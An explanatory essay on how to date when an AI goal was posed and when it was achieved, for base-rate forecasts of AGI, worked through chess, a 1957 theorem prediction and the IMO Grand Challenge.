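# Dating when an AI milestone was posed and when it was achieved

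## What a milestone duration is and who uses it

A milestone duration is the number of years between when a goal for artificial intelligence (AI) is set and when a system first meets it. Forecasters use past durations to estimate how long the field's remaining goals may take. They are usually interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tom Davidson defined in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Choosing the two dates takes judgement, so people who know the same history can arrive at durations that differ by decades.

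A milestone is a stated capability that an AI system either has or has not shown by a given date. "Beats the top-ranked Go player in a match" is a milestone, but "understands language" becomes one only when someone says what would count as understanding. The posing date is when the goal counts as first set, the achievement date is when it counts as met, and the duration is the number of years from the first date to the second. Someone may mention a goal in passing long before anyone writes a program for it, and a system may do the task once long before anyone relies on it. Anyone compiling durations therefore needs a dating rule, written and fixed in advance, for which kind of event determines each date.

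The length of a milestone duration depends heavily on the rule for choosing its start and end dates. Take an invented example, in which the goal is a machine that names a bird from a recording of its song. In 1962 an ornithologist wishes for such a machine in a magazine column, and in 1978 an engineer publishes the first technical paper on the problem. In 1999 a program names ten common species on a conference stage, using recordings its makers picked. In 2014 another program matches a panel of experienced birdwatchers on a fixed set of recordings, and by 2023 a phone app does the job for anyone out walking. A historian of ideas could reasonably start from the column and count only the app as success, which gives 61 years. A computer scientist could just as reasonably start from the paper, since nobody had a plan before it, and stop at the conference demonstration, which gives 21 years.

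| Years from posing to achievement | Stage show (1999) | Match with birdwatchers (2014) | Phone app (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine column (1962) | 37 | 52 | 61 |
| Technical paper (1978) | 21 | 36 | 45 |

### Why forecasters want the number

One way to forecast AGI is to start from the technology. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of Davidson's work, lists the typical questions: how much computation training would take and when that will be affordable, which problems researchers must solve first, and how close the best current systems are to AGI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this kind of approach an inside view. Each answer depends on some theory of how AI works and improves, and a forecaster may distrust all such theories.

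A forecaster taking the outside view estimates how long a goal will take from how long comparable goals took, rather than from the details of how it might be achieved. Those past cases are the reference class, and the frequency or typical duration among them is the base rate. Suppose half of twenty comparable goals took 40 years or less. A forecaster with nothing else to go on would give a newly set goal even odds of being achieved within 40 years. If the goal is already 30 years old, the forecaster drops the cases that took less than 30 years and uses the rest.

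Davidson wrote the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The report opens by imagining someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived, and the report asks what probability they should give to AGI by a later year. Davidson's central answer was about 8% by the end of 2036, as a starting point to adjust using other evidence. This figure doesn't take into account anything AI systems have done since 2020.

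A base rate also depends on what the forecaster considers comparable. Davidson tried four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field sets out to build and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures had the best data of the four, but Davidson rated them the least informative, doubting that proving a theorem is much like developing AGI.

### Three standards of achievement

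The bird-song machine has three possible achievement dates because people use at least three standards for saying that an AI system can do something.

A demonstration is a system doing the task at least once, in public or on record, under conditions that its makers or organisers chose. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated machine translation with a program that had a 250-word vocabulary and translated a few dozen selected Russian sentences into English. The informal history *Some examples of technology timelines* dates the proposal of machine translation to 1924. It says Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016, after which its output became very good.

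Benchmark parity means that a system's score on a fixed test equals or passes the human baseline, which is the score measured for particular people working under particular conditions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a program reached an error rate of about 4.5% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for the better of two trained human annotators, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

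Robust deployment means that a system does the task reliably for ordinary users, at a stated scale and without hidden human help. Parity with human experts does not guarantee it. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that in late 2016 a Google algorithm matched eight ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Researchers later ran five companies' algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, and HealthITAnalytics reported a disappointing result in *Artificial Intelligence Falls Short in Detecting Diabetic Eye Disease*.

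### Which collections exist

The best-known set of dates for AI itself comes from the research group AI Impacts (2020), which published pages on four games and on image classification in October 2020. The pages cover how long machines take to cross the range of human performance, from beginner level to better than the best people.

As an example of the method, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first attempt to 1951, when a program by Christopher Strachey first ran. Arthur Samuel showed a stronger program on television in 1956, which puts beginner level at about 1956. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and won the title when Tinsley withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts counts this as superhuman level, though Chinook never beat Tinsley. Superhuman level therefore came about 38 years after beginner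 level and 43 years after the first attempt. AI Impacts found several discrepancies in its main source, Wikipedia, and called the remaining data somewhat unreliable.

The spans differ greatly between tasks. Go took more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman play (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Chess took about 49 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). The strategy video game StarCraft took about 21 years, with high professional play as the end point (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Image classification took three years.

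These beginner-to-superhuman figures are measured from when a program first plays like a beginner, not from when the goal was posed, which may be decades earlier. In Go, the first program was written in 1968 and beginner level came up to 19 years later. The goal may well be older than that first program. A forecaster who uses these figures as milestone durations will underestimate how long AI goals took to achieve.

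The human levels are uncertain too. For image classification, AI Impacts set beginner level by having five people, its own researchers and some friends, do the task without a time limit; their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project built on the same template, starts from the first ImageNet contest in 2010 and puts the time from first attempt to beginner level at three years. AI Impacts starts from 1998 or earlier and puts it at more than fourteen. Both use a human error rate of 5.1%, but AI Impacts treats it as the top of the human range and has machines passing it in 2015. The independent project treats it as the average human level and dates superhuman performance to 2017, at half that error rate.

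Arithmetic also needs checking. Johnson's page on diabetic retinopathy, also for AI Impacts, gives "about ten years" for progress from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates on the page are 1996 and late 2016, about 20 years apart.

Davidson's list concerns technology and science in general. The 2021 report mentions 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. A supporting document, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, sets out ten of them in a bulleted list and gives a mean of 78 years. Both averages come out exactly if the nuclear item ends with the bomb of 1945 and the DNA item counts twice, once up to 1957 and once up to 2020, so the full list was probably this:

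| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atom bomb | 15 |
| 1927: genetic role of DNA unknown | 1957: relation of DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes on the market | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled heavier-than-air flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
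| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1895: electron and atomic nucleus unknown | 1970: standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification ends | 80 |
| 1789: Lavoisier defines a chemical element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: genetic role of DNA unknown | 2020: gene editing in living cells | 93 |
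| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar supplies 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of US power | 148 |

Hardly any row begins with someone setting the goal that was eventually achieved. Several begin when nobody knew enough to pose the goal. For example, no one in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model. The rows for computers, solar panels and steam begin with a working machine, so under the demonstration standard the milestone had already been achieved by the start date. The rows for computers, electrification, solar power and steam end in mass use. Without these four, the median falls from 75 years to 69 and the mean from 78 to 61. Davidson offered the list as an intuition pump and acknowledged a selection bias, since it omits the many research efforts that failed.

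Mathematics is the only area where people have measured the time from posing to achievement for many goals, because a conjecture usually has an author and a year, and so does its proof. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, another AI Impacts page, found a half-life of roughly 100 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had earlier judged such data too sparse for a meaningful conclusion. A table in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists both dates for conjectures proved since 1960, and the gaps among its early entries range from 8 to 78 years. AI Impacts last updated its list in 2020, before AI systems began to settle many open problems. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions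 to three problems that Paul Erdős had posed (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Another project studied ten technologies, including fusion reactors, quantum computing and AI up to its first funding slump, and recorded when each field began and when it became self-sustaining. A field can sustain itself for decades without reaching its goal, as fusion has, so these spans are not milestone durations either. According to the project's *Overview* of its methods, picking these years was the step that required the most subjective judgement.

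The newest collections concern benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models, aged from 1 to 114 months, and found 29 of them saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separate the leading models. They left human scores out of the definition because good human baselines are often missing. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a cruder threshold, 80% accuracy by any model, and found that models had reached it on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. But these durations start when a benchmark is released, and its makers tend to release it when they think models are nearly ready to attempt it. The goal behind the test, such as answering questions about a text, can be half a century older.

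None of the older collections records how long AI goals took to achieve after they were posed, and no newer collection appears to do so, so anyone who wants these durations has to compile them.

### The order of work

The compiler first words the goal precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a given system meets it. This step comes before the dating because someone who already knows the dates will be tempted to phrase the goal to suit them. The compiler then records when the goal was posed, followed by when it was achieved under a stated standard. If the evidence supports only a range of years, as with beginner-level draughts between 1956 and 1961, the compiler records the range. An unmet goal stays in the set as a censored duration, one known only to exceed the time since the goal was posed, because leaving it out would repeat the selection bias in Davidson's list. The compiler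 then subtracts the dates to get the durations and calculates the base rate. Finally, the compiler tests the forecast by recomputing it under another dating rule that a reasonable person might have chosen and seeing how much it changes.

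## Chess as a worked example of how the dates can differ

Chess has better records than any other AI goal. Players have kept results and ratings for decades, and the people who built chess machines often announced their aims in advance, sometimes with money at stake. Even so, the time from setting the goal to reaching it can be 8 years or 142, depending on which events count as the start and end.

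Some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess play would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts. People usually state the milestone loosely, as "a computer beats the best human at chess".

### The candidate posing dates

In 1864, the English mathematician Charles Babbage claimed in print that a machine could play any game of pure skill, such as noughts and crosses, draughts or chess. In *The Author’s Further Contributions to Human Knowledge* (Standard Ebooks edition), a chapter of his memoirs, he recalled choosing this problem to test his methods. He sketched a mechanism only for noughts and crosses. He thought of exhibiting such a machine to pay for his Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished, but dropped the plan because it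 would take too much of his time. The chapter doesn't give a year for the idea, but places it well after the 1843 translation of a memoir about the engine. The Spectator discussed the claim in July 1864, so that year is safe as the date in print, though Babbage may have had the idea many years earlier.

In 1911, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo demonstrated a machine he had built that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a human opponent's lone king. That date comes from Randell's *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (1982). The Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) gives 1912, and Claude Shannon gave 1914, the year of the article he cited. 1911 is the best choice because Randell's is the scholarly history. Torres wanted to challenge accepted ideas about what machines could not do, and this ending suited that purpose because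 a player can win it by following explicit rules.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out how to program a computer to play a whole game. The program would score positions by adding up the pieces and features such as mobility, and would look some moves ahead, assuming that the opponent always chose the reply worst for the program. Shannon ruled out perfect play because a machine checking a million variations a second would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years for its first move, and he considered merely legal play trivial. He aimed for "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player", which is a much lower bar than beating the world champion. He had presented the paper in March 1949, so counting talks as well as publications would add a year to every duration measured from this paper.

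Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote a chess program for the IBM 704 that took about eight minutes per move. *Computers and Chess*, a popular history, credits it with the first full game of chess by a computer and dates the game to 1957, while Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, gives 1958. The Internet Chess Club also credits Bernstein with a program that played on a six-by-six board, apparently confusing his work with a separate project at Los Alamos.

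In **1957**, Herbert Simon predicted in a talk to operations researchers, written with Allen Newell, that within ten years a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". The talk appeared in print in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, along with predictions about mathematics, music and psychology. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon confirmed the date of the talk and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". By then the chess prediction had come true 30 years late, if at all. It is the earliest candidate here that clearly names the world champion as the target.

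In 1968, the computer scientist John McCarthy bet David Levy, then Scottish champion, that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. The Internet Chess Club puts the stake at $2,500. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* names Newell rather than McCarthy as the other party, but this does not affect the date. Shortly before the deadline in 1978, the program Chess 4.7 won one game and drew another against Levy but lost the match.

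The Fredkin Prize, which dates from 1980, offered $100,000 to the makers of the first computer to beat a world champion. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, from 1997, says that the prize was then 17 years old. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, two smaller awards went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories, who won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to reach master level, and to five students at Carnegie Mellon University, who won $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought.

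### The candidate achievement dates

In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster and once one of the world's best players, at a tournament in California. Time reported that it shared first place there with the former British champion Tony Miles. The Internet Chess Club calls the Larsen game the first recorded win by a machine over a grandmaster, but that depends on what counts as such a win. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* lists another from 1988, by a machine called Hitech over the grandmaster Arnold Denker. A 1989 interview with Garry Kasparov, reproduced in *Chess and Computers*, mentions a third grandmaster, Lajos Portisch, losing to a commercial machine. Kasparov, then world champion, called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous".

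In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games in New York. A compiler who defines the milestone only as "beats the world champion" can also defend earlier dates. Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996, the first of a match that he won 4–2. In 1994 a program called Genius, running on an ordinary PC, beat him in London at 25 minutes a side, as Graham Laight recalled in a forum post, *Chess Tiger* (1999).

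AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list for chess computers. That was higher than both Kasparov's 2851, the human record at the time, and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

The first two dates record demonstrations. The 2006 date is closer to benchmark parity, with a rating list in place of a fixed test.

### What each duration measures

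| Posing date | Win over Larsen (1988) | Match win over Kasparov (1997) | Higher rating (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's remarks (1864) | 124 | 133 | 142 |
| Torres's endgame machine (1911) | 77 | 86 | 95 |
| Shannon's paper (1950) | 38 | 47 | 56 |
| Bernstein's program (1957) | 31 | 40 | 49 |
| Simon and Newell's prediction (1957) | 31 | 40 | 49 |
| McCarthy–Levy bet (1968) | 20 | 29 | 38 |
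| Fredkin Prize (1980) | 8 | 17 | 26 |

Each column ends with a different achievement. In 1988, a computer could beat one of the strongest players in a single game. In 1997, a computer beat the best player over a match. In 2006, a computer could be expected to outscore any human over many games.

The rows differ in how much existed at the start. Counting from Babbage gives the time since someone argued that a chess machine was possible, a century before anyone had a computer to run it on. Counting from Torres gives the time since a machine first played any chess. Shannon's row starts with a technical plan, so its 47 years are the time the field needed to get from a method on paper to beating the champion. If the finish is 2006, the time from that plan to general superiority is 56 years.

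The two 1957 rows contain the same numbers, but the numbers mean different things. Measured from the prediction, a publicly announced target took 40 years to reach, though Simon and Newell allowed ten. AI Impacts counts 49 years of progress from the beginner-level play of Bernstein's program to superhuman play. The evidence for that starting level is weak, because AI Impacts took the program's rating of about 800 from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find Moravec's source.

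Programs already played chess when the bet was made and the prize was offered, and people could judge how the programs were improving. The prize's 17 years show how long it took to reach a well-specified target once a sponsor thought it worth funding. They don't show how long it takes to turn an idea into a working machine, because much of that work had been done by 1980. The 8 years in the bottom row are even less informative, because the $100,000 was not offered for beating Larsen.

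In fact, most cells pair one person's goal with the achievement of a different one. If each goal runs only until a machine did roughly what that person had asked for, the durations look like this:

| Goal as set | First met by | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage, 1864: a machine that can play chess | Bernstein's program, 1957 | 93 |
| Torres, 1911: checkmate with king and rook | Torres's own machine, 1911 | 0 |
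| Shannon, 1950: play like a good human | Belle at master level, early 1980s | just over 30 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: be world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | 40 |
| McCarthy, 1968: beat Levy | Deep Thought, 1988–89 | about 20 |
| Fredkin Prize, 1980: beat a world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | 17 |

Three of these pairings are debatable. Babbage reasoned that the automaton should find the best move in every position. Nobody has built a machine that provably does so for the whole game, and Regan describes complete tables of perfect play only for positions with up to seven pieces. If that is the goal, it is still unmet, and Babbage's row becomes a censored duration of more than 160 years. Simon and Newell wrote "champion", but no computer has held the title, and Deep Blue's match was not for it. The pairing for the bet uses a rating in place of a match. Levy was rated 2380, and the Computer History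 Museum says that Deep Thought's $10,000 prize was for play above 2400.

### Why a match win does not show greater strength

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast of how they will share the points. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. In the version that Regan describes, a player with a lead of *d* rating points can expect this share:

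expected share = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A player with no rating lead is expected to score 50% of the points, and a player with a 200-point lead about 76%. The stronger player is the one expected to score more than 50% over a long run of games, and a match is a short sample of such a run.

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of six, or 58%. Taken at face value, that corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but six games are too few to establish it. If two equal players draw half their games and are equally likely to win each of the others, each player has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. If the machine were 50 points weaker than its opponent and still drew about half its games, it would win roughly one match in five.

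The other evidence from the time is mixed. Kasparov outscored Deep Blue 6½ to 5½ over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, although IBM had improved the machine in between. Other programs did not overtake the best humans straight away either. In *Man vs Machine*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) doubted that computers would inevitably pass the top players, pointing to seven drawn matches in a row between leading humans and leading machines, with no win for either side in five years.

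1997 is a sound date for "wins a match against the world champion" but a doubtful one for "plays better than any human". AI Impacts makes the same distinction and uses ratings to date the second milestone.

### Testing the 2006 date

Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's best, so it would be expected to score 57% against him at his peak. That forecast holds only if the two ratings are on the same scale, but they came from separate pools of players. Kasparov earned his rating against other people, while Rybka's came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tests programs mainly by playing them against one another.

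The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings. If SSDF added 500 points to every program on its list, the forecasts for games between programs would stay the same, so machine games alone cannot show how strong the machines are relative to people. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, made this point in the exchange with Laight when he said that monkeys that played only other monkeys could reach ratings above 2800. Guy Haworth, whose complaint opens Silver's *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (2004), called comparing machine ratings with human ratings a common confusion.

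SSDF knew about the problem. In a passage Laight copied from its website, the association said it had set the list's level using several hundred tournament games between computers and Swedish players, and admitted that such games were getting harder to arrange as programs improved. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six corrections the association made between 1985 and 1989 to match human ratings, and another in 2000. All of them lowered the machines' ratings. The last took off 100 points because the top programs looked too strong compared with humans.

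That single correction matters a great deal to the date. The best program on the list at the end of 2002 stood at 2759. Without the 100-point cut it would have stood at 2859, above Kasparov's 2851, and the same method would have put the crossing in 2002. The list's year-end leaders show how other errors in the scale would move the date:

| Assumed error in the machine ratings | First year above 2851 after correction |
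|---|---|
| 100 points too low | 2002 |
| 50 points too low | 2005 |
| None | 2006 |
| 50 points too high | 2006 |
| 100 points too high | 2008 |
| 300 points too high | 2008 |

Even if the SSDF ratings are far too high, correcting them delays the crossing by only two years, because the top rating jumped from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later. The jump was partly due to SSDF's move to faster hardware.

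The direction of the scale's error is harder to determine. Earlier downward corrections suggest that the machine ratings may have been too high again by 2006. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) gave games against people double weight and estimated Fritz's rating at between 2700 and 2720. In January of that year, ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) had reported 2755 for the top program on the Swedish list, a multiprocessor version of Fritz. The gap is modest, and the two versions may have differed in strength.

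But Sonas also found that no single correction worked against all opponents. The strongest programs scored worse than their ratings predicted against much weaker humans, and better than predicted against players above 2600. In one pair of events in Argentina, the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 against a grandmaster field and the same against a field rated 120 points lower. The first result implied a rating of about 2740 and the second about 2620. A scale fitted to games against ordinary tournament players could therefore understate how well a program would do against Kasparov, which would make the true crossing earlier than the scale indicates.

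AI Impacts also set a high bar by using Kasparov's best rating ever. Comparing the top program with the best player still active might make the date a year or so earlier.

Match results are a check that doesn't depend on the Swedish scale. Leading humans were still drawing matches against computers in 2003. Desktop programs won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and there has been no major human-computer match since. These results make 2002 hard to believe and 2006 quite reasonable. A careful compiler would date greater average strength to between 2004 and 2008, with 2006 as the central estimate.

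### Which choice moved the number most

The choice of posing date changes the result more than the choice of achievement date. Moving the finish from Larsen's defeat to Rybka's rating adds 18 years, whichever start is used, while moving the start from the Fredkin Prize back to Babbage adds 116, whichever finish is used. Even if posing dates before electronic computers are excluded, the start can vary by 30 years, from Shannon's paper to the prize. A compiler who accepts only goals that name the world champion still has to choose between 1957 and 1980, a difference of 23 years. Choosing between Deep Blue's match and Rybka's rating as the finish changes the result by nine years.

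## Writing down the goal before looking for dates

The goal "a computer beats the best human at chess" is loose enough to fit both 1997 and 2006. Someone who tightens the wording only after seeing the dates can justify almost any duration. They will accept the early system if they expect AI to advance quickly, or notice what it lacked if they expect slow progress, and they will have a reasonable defense either way. Writing the goal down before looking for dates removes most of this freedom.

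For old goals, the person compiling the dates usually knows the outcome, so writing the goal down first only partly protects against fitting it to that outcome. It helps to draft the statement from the original source alone, then have someone with no stake in the forecast decide which events meet it. It also helps to keep a dated record of every later change and the reason for it.

### What a usable statement fixes

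A usable statement fixes the task, the level of performance, the conditions and time allowed, the human help permitted, the cost, and who may judge. For the invented bird-song machine, "names a bird from a recording of its song" might become:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Name the species in a one-minute recording, from a list of 200 |
| Level | As many right answers as the median of 20 experienced birdwatchers |
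| Conditions and time | Outdoor recordings that the makers have never heard; one minute per answer |
| Human help | None once the recording starts |
| Cost | No more than a birdwatcher would charge |
| Judge | Two ornithologists with no connection to the makers |

If the list had ten species and the makers could pick the recordings, the stage show of 1999 might already qualify.

Human help is easy to overlook because it can come before or after the part that people watch. Someone may have translated the problem into a form the machine can read, or picked the best of a hundred answers. Cost matters because an expensive success is weak evidence of when people will be able to use the system. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved nine open problems in mathematics for a few hundred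 dollars each. At a million dollars each, the proofs would be just as correct, but few mathematicians could afford to use the agent.

For a historical goal, the compiler should copy the whole passage, because a famous sentence can mislead on its own. People often quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs in rough physical surroundings. It is therefore unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

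### A vague goal: an important new theorem

In the same 1957 talk as their chess prediction, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (quoted in Conversable Economist). The prediction names a task and loosely indicates the level of performance required, but leaves open how much human help is allowed, what the cost can be, and who decides whether a theorem is important. At least four later results could count as achieving it.

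**The four-colour theorem (1976, 19 years).** The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite number of cases, and a computer worked through them because the work was too long for people. The theorem is clearly important, so whether it meets the goal depends on what counts as "discover". The two mathematicians supplied the strategy, as Liu (2026) notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

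**The Robbins conjecture (1996, 39 years).** The question, open since the 1930s, was whether every structure obeying three short equations is a Boolean algebra, the algebra behind "and", "or" and "not". William McCune's program EQP found a proof that it is. No person supplied the steps, so whether this case counts depends on the meaning of "important". A compiler who measures importance by how long a problem stayed open will accept it, but one who measures it by how much the answer changed the rest of mathematics may not.

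Liu would exclude both results for a different reason, calling them more or less brute-force searches in which the computer proposed no new ideas and a human with enough time could have done the same. Requiring new ideas is a reasonable reading of "discover". Asking whether a human with enough time could have done the same is a poor test, because a person with unlimited time and paper could also carry out every calculation inside a modern AI model.

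**The unit distance conjecture (May 2026, 69 years).** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, or only slightly faster growth than *n* itself. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by using ideas from algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more such pairs. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. In a comment on it, Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". This result best fits both "important" and "discover". Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the model proved something few people expected to be true.

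**The Riemann hypothesis (November 2026, 69 years).** The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The result is indisputably important, so whether it meets the goal depends on how "computer" is interpreted. In the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that current AI could not have done it alone. If the goal requires a computer to work unaided, the Riemann proof doesn't meet it, but the duration is still 69 years because of the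 unit distance result six months earlier.

The word "new" also needs care. On 25 December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student, posted an AI proof of another Erdős problem, number 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved without human help. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine reports. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team. Anyone compiling dates should wait for a proper literature search before recording one.

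On the strictest reading of "discover", the computer must come up with the theorem as well as the proof. None of the four results clearly meets this standard, since people had posed all four questions. Liu mentions an arithmetic geometry paper that a Google DeepMind agent produced without human intervention in February 2026, but lists it among small research results. A compiler who uses this strict reading, also requires the theorem to be "important", and finds no other candidate would record a censored duration of more than 69 years.

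The rest of the talk gives some help in choosing between readings. Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", which suggests he expected the computer to do the creative part. That counts against 1976. It doesn't settle how important the theorem had to be, so the compiler has to make a choice and write it down. Here are three ways to do it:

| Goal, made precise | First met by | Years from 1957 |
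|---|---|---|
| A proof of a problem open for 25 years depends on a computer calculation too long to do by hand | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 19 |
| A program finds the whole proof of a problem open for 25 years, with no human supplying steps | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 39 |
| A program does this, and independent experts judge the result worthy of a leading general journal | Unit distance conjecture, 2026 | 69 |

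All three are clear enough for a stranger to apply, but the durations they give differ by up to 50 years. Which one to use depends on what the duration is for. The 19-year figure measures how long computers took to become indispensable to one major proof. The 69-year figure is more relevant to someone forecasting when machines will do a research mathematician's job.

Mathematicians can state a task with complete precision. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a statement of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The statement was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could adjust the goal to fit the result. When Alpöge's proof appeared, volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly the library's statement, according to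 the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Writing the goal as a formal statement works only if the statement means what people think it means. After OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Even a perfect formal statement specifies only the task and how success is judged. For example, the Lean check established that the Riemann proof is correct, but not how much of the work Claude did.

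### A precise goal: the IMO Grand Challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2019 a group of researchers including Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research set a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposes these conditions:

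- **Input and output:** the AI receives each problem written in Lean and must produce a proof in Lean.
- **Credit:** Lean must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, and there are no marks for partial solutions.
- **Resources:** the AI gets the same time as a human contestant but may use any amount of computation.
- **Reproducibility:** the AI must be open source, public before the contest begins and easy for others to reproduce, and it may not use the internet.
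- **Score:** the AI must earn enough points for a gold medal.

The conditions cover nearly everything on the checklist. They deliberately set no limit on cost, which is better than omitting it by accident. In a discussion that Commelin (2019) started under the title *F2F*, Selsam said the aim was to agree on scoring beforehand, because relying on human judges might cause arguments afterward. The page calls its rules "only a preliminary proposal", and that caused trouble later.

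In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. In July 2025 newer models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

| Condition | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
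| Gold-medal score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Problems and proofs in Lean | Mostly | No | No |
| Contest time limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open source, public beforehand | No | No | No |

I say "mostly" because AlphaGeometry 2 used a separate language for geometry. Experts translated the 2024 problems by hand, which was allowed because the rules gave the AI a formal version to start from. The AI more clearly failed to meet the time limit. One problem took minutes, but others took up to three days, as the programmer Simon Willison records on his blog. In the thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the challenge's committee, asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem.

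The 2025 models read the ordinary problem statements and wrote proofs in English. Google DeepMind (2025) quoted the IMO's president, who confirmed the score and said graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs instead. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of the conditions, which included two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Most people would call these results closer to winning a gold medal than the 2024 result, but they are further from meeting the requirement for Lean.

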